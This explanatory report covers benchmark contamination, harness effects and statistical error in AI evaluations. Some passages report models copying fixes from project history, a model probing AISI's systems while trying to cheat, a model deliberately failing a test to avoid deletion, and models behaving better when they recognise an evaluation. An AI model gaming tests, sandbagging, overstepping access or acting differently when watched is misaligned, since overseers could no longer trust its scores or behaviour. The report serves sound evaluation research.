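GPT-5 received each task's identification number, description, human-written fix and tests. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal any information it had about the task. GPT-5 could change the other model's general instructions, ask different questions, and write the opening words of its reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information the other model had revealed and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 then adjusted its approach. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might give them away, another judge checked the strong cases for hints that revealed too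 much. OpenAI's staff also read the strong examples the company published.

All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes. Given only the task number, django-11099, Gemini wrote out the new pattern for valid usernames, with the correct line numbers. GPT-5.2 received the number of another Django task and most of its one-line description, which said that the login code shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It gave the exact fix, including a check for a missing password that wasn't mentioned in the text it received. For a task from Astropy, a library for astronomy, Opus 4.5 named the right file and function, quoted a comment from the code word for word, and reproduced the lines below it.

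Some of these examples are more convincing than others. Gemini's is hard to explain except by memory, because a task number contains no clue about usernames. A good programmer could have guessed most of GPT-5.2's repair from the hint, though probably not the password check. The Opus example is the weakest, because the comment it quoted is among the lines that the repair deleted. The comment was therefore in Astropy's public code before anyone fixed the bug, and every model that takes the test has access to it. GPT-5's message to Opus had also revealed that the repair stopped an automatic conversion, which made it easy to infer that those lines had to be deleted. Opus had clearly learned Astropy's old code well, but this example doesn't prove that it had been exposed to the repair.

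OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so nobody can use the probe to tell which model had the biggest advantage. It also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and acknowledged that the three models it chose probably differed in ability. A failed probe doesn't rule out memorization either, because a model may recall something when shown the faulty code that it couldn't recite in 15 turns.

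Above all, the probe does not measure how many points contamination adds to a score. OpenAI wrote that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it, but gave no figure. Even a figure would be hard to interpret, because a short, simple fix is easier both to remember and to work out from scratch.

### How many points a leak adds

A leaked answer raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise have failed the task. If the answers to *k* of a benchmark's *n* tasks leak to a model that would have solved a share *p* of those *k* tasks anyway, the leak adds at most *k*(1 − *p*)/*n* to its score. For example, if 100 of 500 answers leak and the model would have solved 80% of those 100 tasks anyway, its score rises by at most four percentage points.

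OpenAI judged 31 of the tasks that GPT-5.2 solved to be almost impossible without inside knowledge, so *p* should be close to zero for them. That gives a gain of about 31/500, or six points. The true effect could be smaller, because the model may have guessed some of the unstated requirements, or larger, because remembered answers may have helped with ordinary tasks too. In the comparison that Anthropic published with Opus 4.6, five leading models scored between 76.2% and 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. If one of them gained six points from leaks and another gained none, their order could easily be wrong.

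To measure the effect properly, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without the leaked material, which would be extremely expensive for a leading model. Outsiders instead compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The model can't have memorised a bug reported after that date, so a sharp drop in scores on newer tasks suggests that memory helped with the older ones.

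SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps collecting fresh tasks, makes this kind of comparison possible. *SWE-rebench February Results*, a short news item, reports that the top six models were 1.3 points apart on SWE-bench Verified but nearly six points apart on the fresh tasks. The wider gap is not enough to show how some models got their scores, although the item treats it as a sign of this. All six scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, where faulty tasks put the practical limit near 84%, so they had little room to differ. A harder test would have spread them out even if none had memorised anything. A better check is how far each model's score falls between old and new tasks of equal difficulty, and whether some fall much further than others.

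Tasks are hard to keep equally difficult when they come from whatever bugs people reported that month. The cutoff date can also be misleading, because a company may add newer data in later stages of training.

A parallel test avoids some of these problems. Researchers write new tasks that match the old ones in subject, format and difficulty, then give both sets to the same models. If one model does much better on the old set while others do equally well on both, that model has probably seen the old tasks. Researchers still have to judge whether the two sets are equally hard, and writing long programming tasks is expensive. A parallel test also can't detect whether a model has practiced on the same type of task. A model trained on thousands of imitation SWE-bench problems will do well on both the original and the copy.

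### The footnotes at launch

Before OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, it ran its memory probe on that benchmark too. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. But two months later, in the detailed results of *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), OpenAI marked SWE-Bench Pro with the asterisk about memorisation that Ganhotra noted.

In the table, GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.3%. OpenAI's footnote said that labs had noticed the evidence, but it didn't identify the labs, the models or the number of tasks. Readers who saw the footnote beside a table led by a competitor's model might well assume that the competitor's model had memorised the answers. OpenAI didn't say that it had, or that GPT-5.5 was free of the problem. Further up the page, it presented the 58.6% without an asterisk, as an achievement.

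In a footnote to its *Claude Opus 4.7* announcement, Anthropic reports results for SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual after excluding every problem that showed signs of memorisation. It found that Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 held.

That is a reasonable check for customers wondering whether to upgrade, but it doesn't help anyone choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI. Two successive models from the same company have probably seen much of the same material, so memorisation is least likely to distort a comparison between them. To know that the margin held, Anthropic must have calculated both models' scores without the flagged problems, but it published neither those scores nor the number of problems it left out.

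The blogger ddxgz, in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, criticised both footnotes on these grounds and concluded that Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 was "NOT real". The criticism is fair, but it doesn't prove that conclusion. Memorisation could have raised either score, so the true gap might be smaller or larger than 5.7 points, and the companies haven't disclosed enough to tell which.

### Copying from the project's history

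VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* explains that each SWE-Bench Pro task rolls a project's code back to just before a repair. But the test environments included the project's record of changes, which still contained the later ones, including the repair that solved the task.

Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, summarises figures from Datacurve's blog showing that reading the original repair played a part in about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes on SWE-Bench Pro and about 25% of Opus 4.6's. Datacurve's judge marked more than 12% of each model's attempts as cheating. Copying added about 12 points to Opus 4.7's score in Datacurve's runs if the model could have solved none of the tasks it passed with the repair's help honestly, and much less if it could have solved most of them.

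These figures are tentative. Each model made three attempts at each of 30 tasks, so 12% is only about 11 attempts. Nobody had replicated the result when Machine Herald reported it in late May, and Anthropic had not responded publicly. The figures also come from Datacurve's runs, not the ones behind Anthropic's published 64.3%. Anthropic did not say on its launch page whether it had hidden the later history for its own runs.

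Hiding the answers is fairly easy. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes everything recorded after the date of the bug report and cuts off network access. For SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS gives the model a new history with a single entry, blocks the main addresses of the code-hosting site GitHub, and restores the original record only for grading. CAIS warns that its fixes may not catch everything and that the official version of the tests may still have the flaw. Two companies can therefore both report a score on "SWE-Bench Pro" even though only one of them removed the answers.

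Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026. Two months later, it began checking for cheating in the command-line test it had kept, and it now gives a score of zero to attempts that passed by copying. It also publishes the share of attempts that lost credit for this.

### Answers on the open web

BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark, measures how well a model searches the web by asking 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts. Test materials have ended up online, and a model that searches well enough may come across them. Cutting off the network can't solve this, because the model needs the web to take the test.

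In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores of Claude Opus 4.6 after improving its method for detecting answers taken from test materials. The new method flagged 11 such answers in the model's best set-up, in which one agent hands out work to several others. Anthropic says that in two of these cases, the model had first recognised which test it was taking. The company blocked the leaked pages and ran the 11 questions again. Opus 4.6 still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

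The rerun shows that counting copied answers is a poor way to measure how much a score is inflated. The 11 copied answers added only 0.24 points out of a possible 0.87, because the model could find most of the facts by itself. A weaker model should gain more from a leak, and Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are consistent with this. Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 flagged answers, but it got only five of those questions right on the second attempt, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

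Anthropic corrected the scores less thoroughly for the simpler set-up, in which one agent works alone. It checked only the best-scoring version of each model and marked the newly flagged answers (three for Opus and nine for Sonnet) wrong without rerunning them. This probably made the corrected scores slightly too low.

The admission did Anthropic little harm, because the correction took only a quarter of a point off a score that the company had advertised as the best so far. But Anthropic gave the number of cases and the scores before and after, which both SWE-bench footnotes omit. The main doubt is whether the detector missed other cases. Anthropic's first method had overlooked all 11, and an improved detector also found three more cases of cheating on Humanity's Last Exam, which lowered that score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

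The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds for the same reason. In its most striking case, a configuration error had made a cybersecurity test impossible to solve. While trying to cheat, the model ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Besides distorting scores, a faulty task may lead a capable model to cheat if it can't succeed honestly.

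### Models that recognise a test

A model that identifies BrowseComp from its questions shows evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it is being tested. Such awareness does little harm to most tests of skill. Knowing that a problem comes from a mathematics competition doesn't give a model the solution, unless it can also recall or look up the answer. It also doesn't matter if the model tries harder because it suspects a test, since the tester wants to see its best work.

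Tests of behaviour are much more vulnerable. They check whether a model will, for example, take a forbidden shortcut when it thinks it can get away with it. A model that recognises the test may behave well only because it is being tested, in which case the tester learns nothing about how it behaves the rest of the time.

One important exception for skill tests is that a model may deliberately do badly. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to protect itself. A deliberately low score would hardly matter on a sales chart, but it could make the tests that companies use to decide on safeguards unreliable.

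Models now recognize tests very often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Models don't always disclose such suspicions. In earlier AISI tests that IAPS cites, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

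Researchers can sometimes detect that a model recognizes a test even if it doesn't say so. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, examined the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. A simple statistical classifier could use that activity to distinguish test prompts from prompts from real use. So the model represents the difference internally, although that doesn't prove it behaves differently as a result.

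The 96% figure has the same limitation, because a model that almost always suspects a test might behave the same way whether or not it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and argues that it matters more than how often a model is suspicious.

A small experiment suggests that at least one recent model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them into a shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time without that sentence and 7% of the time with it. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of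 days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It covers a single artificial task, and a model that is told it is being tested may not react like one that only suspects it. But if the result held more widely, a behaviour test that Fable 5.2 recognised would understate its rate of misbehaviour by a factor of about five.

According to cheema, Anthropic examined the internal activity of its newest model, Mythos 5.2, during automated audits. It found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

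## How the test set-up brings out or hides ability

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model had two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, measured both itself, using the same model and the same games. The scores differed because the harnesses differed, mainly in how much of the model's earlier thinking they kept from one move to the next.

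Comparing two models is fair only if both had a similar chance to show what they can do. Companies rarely publish enough detail to check this. When they do, the set-up often affects the scores by more than the gap between the models.

### Three things a score can report

Testers put very different amounts of effort into elicitation (bringing out a model's full ability), so a score can mean at least three things.

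A benchmark score may show what a model does *by default*, as customers receive it. *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 runs at high reasoning effort in the coding tool Claude Code and at medium effort on Claude.ai. A score may also show *the most the developer could get* out of the model. Anthropic ran most of its published tests of Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, and OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives each model's best score at any effort level. A score may also show what the model does *under a common set-up* used for every model, as ARC Prize's 62.7% does.

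Each kind of score has a legitimate use. A firm that will use a coding assistant as it comes should look at default performance, and a researcher comparing models may prefer a common set-up. Someone assessing whether a model is dangerous needs to know the most it can do. A table that puts one kind of score next to another can mislead readers.

### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks, it can solve those tasks, provided that the grader was sound and the answers hadn't leaked. It may have failed the other 40% because it lacked the ability, or because it lacked a tool, ran out of time or misread a badly written instruction. A better set-up could turn some of those failures into successes, so the score is a lower bound on the model's ability and doesn't show how much higher that ability might be.

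GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored only 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. This puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which summarises old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score rose to 38.3% and it produced about a sixth as much text.

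A test that understates a model's ability does little harm to a buyer, who can't use ability that their own tools don't bring out and at worst misses a good deal. It is a bigger problem for a safety team, which has to estimate before release what the most determined person could achieve by misusing the model. That person can choose the set-up, spend months improving it and try again after each failure.

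A score depends on how many attempts the test allows. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher rate applies to an attacker who can check each answer, but a customer who can't tell which of the four is right should expect something close to 88%.

Both companies try to allow for this by testing for dangerous abilities with fewer restrictions. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, and OpenAI left out the product's safeguards when it tested Astra's ability to write software exploits. Even these scores are lower bounds, because an outsider may later build a better harness than the developer had.

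### How much each setting matters

Even a short *instruction* can affect a close result. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, fails any patch that changes a file outside the task's scope, even if the change is helpful. Fable 5.1 sometimes made such changes at high effort. Anthropic found that asking the model to be brief reduced them, but published its scores without that instruction. OpenAI gave Astra a message telling it, among other things, to avoid "unrelated cleanup". Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 5.1 63.6%. OpenAI disclosed the message, which resembles one in its Codex product, and said it hadn't optimised it for the test. But neither company published how many points such an instruction adds, so the 0.9-point lead is very weak evidence that Astra is the better coder.

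Access to tools can double a model's score or barely change it. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could crop the image and run code. On GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about professional documents, it scored 85.4% without tools and 85.1% with them. The format of the material matters too. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 67.1% on OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about old US Treasury bulletins, when it received the documents as text. Databricks, which made the benchmark, tested Fable 5, the version of the same model with safeguards, on images of the pages, and it scored 57.9%.

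The *harness* can change which model scores higher. CAIS ran models on SWE-Bench Pro in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line, and reran OpenAI's models in Codex, the harness OpenAI builds for them.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
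| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in the companies' own figures, but 6.2 points lower when both were run in the same plain harness. The smallest OpenAI model scored almost 15 points lower in that harness than in OpenAI's own figures, while Opus 4.6 scored higher in it than in Anthropic's published run.

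*Reasoning effort* sets how much a model thinks before it acts. The company behind the code editor Cursor tested Fable 5.1 on its own benchmark and got 68.0% at medium effort and 73.4% at maximum. The size of the effect depends on the other settings. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum, but in the harness that kept its reasoning, it scored 98.0% and 98.6%. More effort can also lower scores. Fable 5.1 did best on FrontierCode at medium effort, because at higher settings it made more of the unrequested changes that the grader penalises.

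A limit on *tokens, turns or time* can stop a model before it finishes. OpenAI tested whether models could exploit 20 software vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits. Its successor, Astra, scored 39.0%, which is about seven times the first score but only a little over three times the second. OpenAI's table shows the 5.5%, with a footnote explaining the limit, but for a while after launch it showed 11.5%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which cites reporting by Fortune. On another exploit test, though, OpenAI removed a six-hour limit and said this made little difference because its models work quickly.

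The same runs can produce different scores depending on the *number of attempts* that must succeed. On Toolathlon, which tests work across office and web applications, Claude Opus 5 tried every task three times. It succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, solving 87.0% of tasks at least once and 73.1% all three times. If its chance of success had been 80.6% on every task, it would have solved 99% at least once (1 − (1 − 0.806)³) and 52% all three times (0.806³). The real figures are much closer together because the model solves most tasks reliably and a few almost never, so extra attempts help only with the tasks in between.

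Testers also have to decide how to count refusals. Anthropic's safeguards may stop Fable from answering a question about biology or cybersecurity and pass the question to an older Claude model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports scores with and without credit for tasks where another model helped. Without that credit, Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, falls from 85.02% to 79.03%. On SRE Bench, where other models helped with 195 of 262 tasks, its score falls from 22.90% to 10.69%.

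The effect was even larger for Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Its rank fell from second to 94th. The lower score greatly understates what Fable 5 knows about science, but the higher one includes another model's work.

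*Timeouts and crashes* can make a run fail even when the model has done nothing wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 76.2% on Toolathlon's public leaderboard, but Anthropic measured 79.9%. Anthropic attributes the difference to 11 of 324 attempts in which the benchmark's own harness produced no work. The leaderboard counts those attempts as failures.

### The launch tables of September 2026

Marie compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published in the first week of September and found that they combined results from each company's own tests with figures from rivals and public leaderboards, although the tables look as if they all report the same tests.

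Most of the companies said they took at least some of their rivals' scores from other sources. Anthropic's system card states that figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies or from leaderboards. Marie reports that Google used rivals' own figures unless it noted otherwise, and that Meta chose from its own tests, leaderboards and rivals' announcements. This was already normal practice in May, when Google (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on SWE-Bench Pro with an internal version of its own harness but took competitors' scores on another coding test from a leaderboard.

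Marie inferred that OpenAI had copied Anthropic's figures because the same numbers appeared in both companies' results. OpenAI's row for Humanity's Last Exam gives three Claude models 65.0%, 63.8% and 63.6%, the same scores as Anthropic's. Marie also found Anthropic's figures in OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench 4.0. That row has since changed and now lists Fable 5 at 44.5%, which matches the public leaderboard, instead of Anthropic's 42.0%.

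Copying a published score is often reasonable, as Marie says, because a company may not know how to get the best out of a rival's model. The comparison becomes unfair when a company tunes the set-up for its new model but uses an older or less carefully obtained score for the rival. Meta's headline result has some of these problems. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4% on DeepSWE, ahead of Astra's 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash's 73.7% and Fable 5.1's 67.4%. Tenten (2026) points out that Meta ran this test itself and that the result was not on the public leaderboard as of September 4. The competitors' figures in Meta's table came from that leaderboard.

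The score Meta advertised also came from the "max reasoning" version of Muse Spark 1.3, which customers could not yet use. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that this version was still "coming soon". Meta's *Muse Spark* page compares the new model at maximum effort with Muse Spark 1.2 at the "xhigh" setting, so some of the apparent progress may come from the difference in effort level.

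Claude Opus 5's scores are a good check on the tables because several companies reported its scores on tests with the same names.

| Benchmark | Score for Opus 5 | Published by | What is known about the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | Anthropic, copied by Google | August 2026 tasks with later fixes, some from Anthropic; partial credit |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 70.2% | OpenAI | Tasks that work offline, official settings; partial credit |
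| OSWorld 2.0 | 68.3% | Meta | Source unclear |
| AutomationBench | 26.9% | Anthropic and OpenAI | The benchmark's leaderboard, with private tasks |
| AutomationBench | 50.3% | Meta | Source unclear |

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's 75.4% is the average share of each task that Opus 5 completed, and the model finished only 39.6% of the tasks entirely. Anthropic used the benchmark authors' revised tasks and added corrections that it had reported to them. It warned readers not to compare the results with those from earlier versions. Google's reuse of the 75.4% was therefore fair only if it had tested Gemini on the same corrected tasks.

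OpenAI's table lists Astra at 72.6% and Opus 5 at 70.2%, but Opus 5 also has a score of 75.4%, which would put it ahead. OpenAI was right to use the lower score, because the benchmark's developers had measured it on the same offline tasks that Astra took. OpenAI left the space for Fable 5.1 blank, although Anthropic had published a score of 77.9% for it on the corrected tasks. Leaving the space blank was more honest than using a score from a different test, but a reader who skips the footnotes could easily conclude that Astra was the best model at using a computer.

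On AutomationBench, which simulates office work across many business applications, the score Meta reports for Opus 5 is nearly twice the one Anthropic reports, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it is more than twice (46.7% against 19.6%). A slightly better harness can't explain gaps that large. Because both models scored so much higher, Meta probably used different tasks or a more generous scoring rule, such as partial credit. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol in both sets of results, by 3.6 points in Meta's and 7.3 in Anthropic's.

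A company can test its rivals' models itself instead of copying figures, but its results may still differ from theirs. OpenAI tested Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of conversations written by doctors, and reported a score of 58.1% after adjusting for the length of its answers. Anthropic reported 62.1%. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 as the grader, and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8. Astra's score of 63.4% is about five points ahead of Fable 5.1 by OpenAI's figure and about one point ahead by Anthropic's.

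The most misleading row in OpenAI's table is ARC-AGI-3, with 99.9% for Astra, 30.2% for Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote discloses that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness, but not that Sol's score came from ARC Prize's standard one. TNW, which admits that it repeated the comparison in its launch coverage, says a fair comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, which is still a huge improvement.

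The comparison with Opus 5 is even weaker. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 using it. The group had a product to promote, and its harness may have given the model more help than OpenAI's did. But if the result is right, the difference in harnesses explains most of the almost 70-point gap in OpenAI's table.

### A common harness or each company's own

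One remedy is to test every model in the same harness, so that a company can't raise its score by spending more time on the software around its model. CAIS does this for fairness, and ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that favours no company and leaves the model to decide what to remember.

But the same harness can suit one model much better than another. Willison quotes Meta as saying it trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with its own harness, Muse Code, to get the best performance when customers use both. In a different harness, such a model may have to use unfamiliar tools. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their private reasoning, so they perform worse in a harness that discards it. CAIS's results show how much this handicap can vary between models.

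Epoch AI tries to reduce the handicap on SWE-bench Verified by including two editing tools in its standard harness, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. The harness is otherwise a simple loop. Scores still rose significantly when Epoch upgraded the harness, its working environments and its token limits in February 2026, which shows that the earlier scores had partly reflected the limits of the set-up. Epoch had to retest key models, and it now also publishes some results from Claude Code and Codex.

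OpenAI favours the other remedy, testing each model with the settings its developer recommends. It made this case in July, after tripling its own score, so it had an obvious interest. The argument is still good, because a test without retained reasoning and compaction measures a product that few customers would choose. Both are ordinary features of OpenAI's products, any developer can switch them on, and neither contains hints about puzzle games.

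The weakness of this approach is that a company with more engineers and computing power can keep tuning its harness until the harness is doing part of the task. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a more elaborate harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs. Astra built a maze solver for one game and extended it to predict the movements of guards. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and does not compare them directly with those of its human players, who had no such help.

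The right harness for a test depends on the question. A buyer who plans to use Codex should look at how a model performs in Codex, at the effort level the buyer will pay for. To show that one model is inherently better than another, testers need to compare them in the same harness, and preferably repeat the comparison in others, since CAIS's ranking might change in a harness other than Terminus-2. For a dangerous ability, testers should try the developer's harness and any others that might bring the ability out, and base safeguards on the highest credible score.

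ARC Prize has decided to publish results from both its standard harness and the developer's settings, clearly labeled. This is the best available option because the gap between the two scores is itself useful. For example, it showed that Astra's performance depended heavily on keeping its earlier reasoning. Publishing both results also means paying for two sets of runs, and Astra's best results in the two harnesses cost about $45,000 in total.

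## Random variation and hardware effects

Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The benchmark has 66 tasks, so Kimi's two-point lead amounts to little more than one task. Even if each model had a harness that suited it, a lead that small could easily come from chance or from the computers that ran the test.

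A benchmark score depends partly on which tasks the test includes, random variation between runs, and the hardware used. Repeating the test averages out the variation between runs, but only adding tasks reduces the error from which tasks were chosen. Neither corrects for a difference in hardware, such as one model having more memory available than another.

### The choice of tasks

Most people who look at a model's score on SWE-bench Verified want to know how well it would fix other bugs, since programmers fixed the benchmark's 500 bugs long ago. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, therefore treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score.

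The *standard error* is the typical size of that difference. If a model attempts *n* tasks once each and solves a share *p* of them, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a model that solves 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score should contain the model's true pass rate about 95% of the time, so this model's 95% interval is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. For a model that solves half of 66 tasks, the standard error is 6.2 points and the interval is plus or minus 12. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks.

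The formula assumes that the tasks are unrelated, and it can greatly understate the standard error when they aren't. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large as the simple one. The effect seems much smaller for SWE-bench Verified, which draws its tasks from 12 projects. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examined 129 public submissions and found that differences between projects typically accounted for only about 3% of the variation in results. Testers who save money by using part of the benchmark should still spread their tasks across many projects, because 40 tasks from two projects gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks drawn at random from all 12.

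### The same model, run again

A language model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much this randomness affects scores on SWE-bench Verified. They ran three open models in two harnesses and at two temperatures, ten times for each combination, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. For example, DeepSWE-preview scored from 28.8% to 32.4% with nothing changed between runs.

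Setting the temperature to zero should make a model choose the most likely token every time, but the scores still varied. Tiny rounding differences in a server's calculations can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. In two runs of one Django task at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The "search" run looked in a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The "check" run searched the whole directory and solved the task.

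The 6-point figure is the gap between the best and worst of ten runs, so it overstates how much scores usually vary. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so two runs would typically differ by a little under 2. The models were also much weaker than the ones companies advertise, and stronger models appear to be more consistent. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, a study from Amazon Web Services, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 80.8% of tasks in a single attempt and 82.5% in at least one of two. Because a second attempt rarely changed the result, the standard deviation between full runs should be only about 0.6 points. The same calculation gives about 0.8 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

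Detecting a small improvement can still take many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that if scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a tester needs nine runs of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs of each for a 1-point improvement. Even then, the tester would not know whether the better system would also do better on tasks outside these 500.

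### What repeated runs cannot fix

The variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, has two parts. Let *D* be the variance that comes from some tasks being harder than others, and *R* the average variance between attempts at the same task. If a model attempts each of *n* tasks *K* times, the variance of its average score is

(*D* + *R*/*K*)/*n*

Increasing *K* reduces only *R*'s contribution to the variance. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly across the tasks, from 0% on the hardest to 100% on the easiest. *D* is then 1/12 and *R* is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds. On a test of 66 such tasks, four attempts would lower the standard error from 6.2 points to 4.4, and an unlimited number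 would lower it only to 3.6.

Terminal-Bench's published margins leave out the larger source of error, the choice of tasks. *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a leaderboard page from Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8% ± 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 61.8% ± 2.9, and says the margins reflect variation between runs. If ±3.1 is a 95% margin based on five attempts per task, including the error from the choice of tasks would widen it to about ±10. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls it incorrect to base such intervals on run-to-run variation alone, as Terminal-Bench's developers had done for an earlier version. The narrower margin applies only to a model's performance on these 66 tasks.

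The LessWrong forum post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* reanalysed the public results of 26 combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, treating the benchmark's 89 tasks as a sample. In 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Many of these gaps would have looked real if the analysis had treated every attempt as independent, because the uncertainty intervals would have been about half as wide. Across all 325 possible pairs, however, 77% of the gaps were large enough to distinguish from chance. The leaderboard therefore separates strong systems from mediocre ones fairly well, but it is nearly useless for deciding whether first place is better than second.

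### Comparing two models task by task

When two models take the same test, much of the luck in the choice of tasks affects both equally, because they face the same easy and hard ones. A comparison of total scores ignores this, but a *paired comparison* accounts for it by taking the difference between the models' results on each task. The difference is 1 if only model A solved the task, −1 if only model B did, and 0 if both succeeded or both failed. The standard error of A's lead in average score is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

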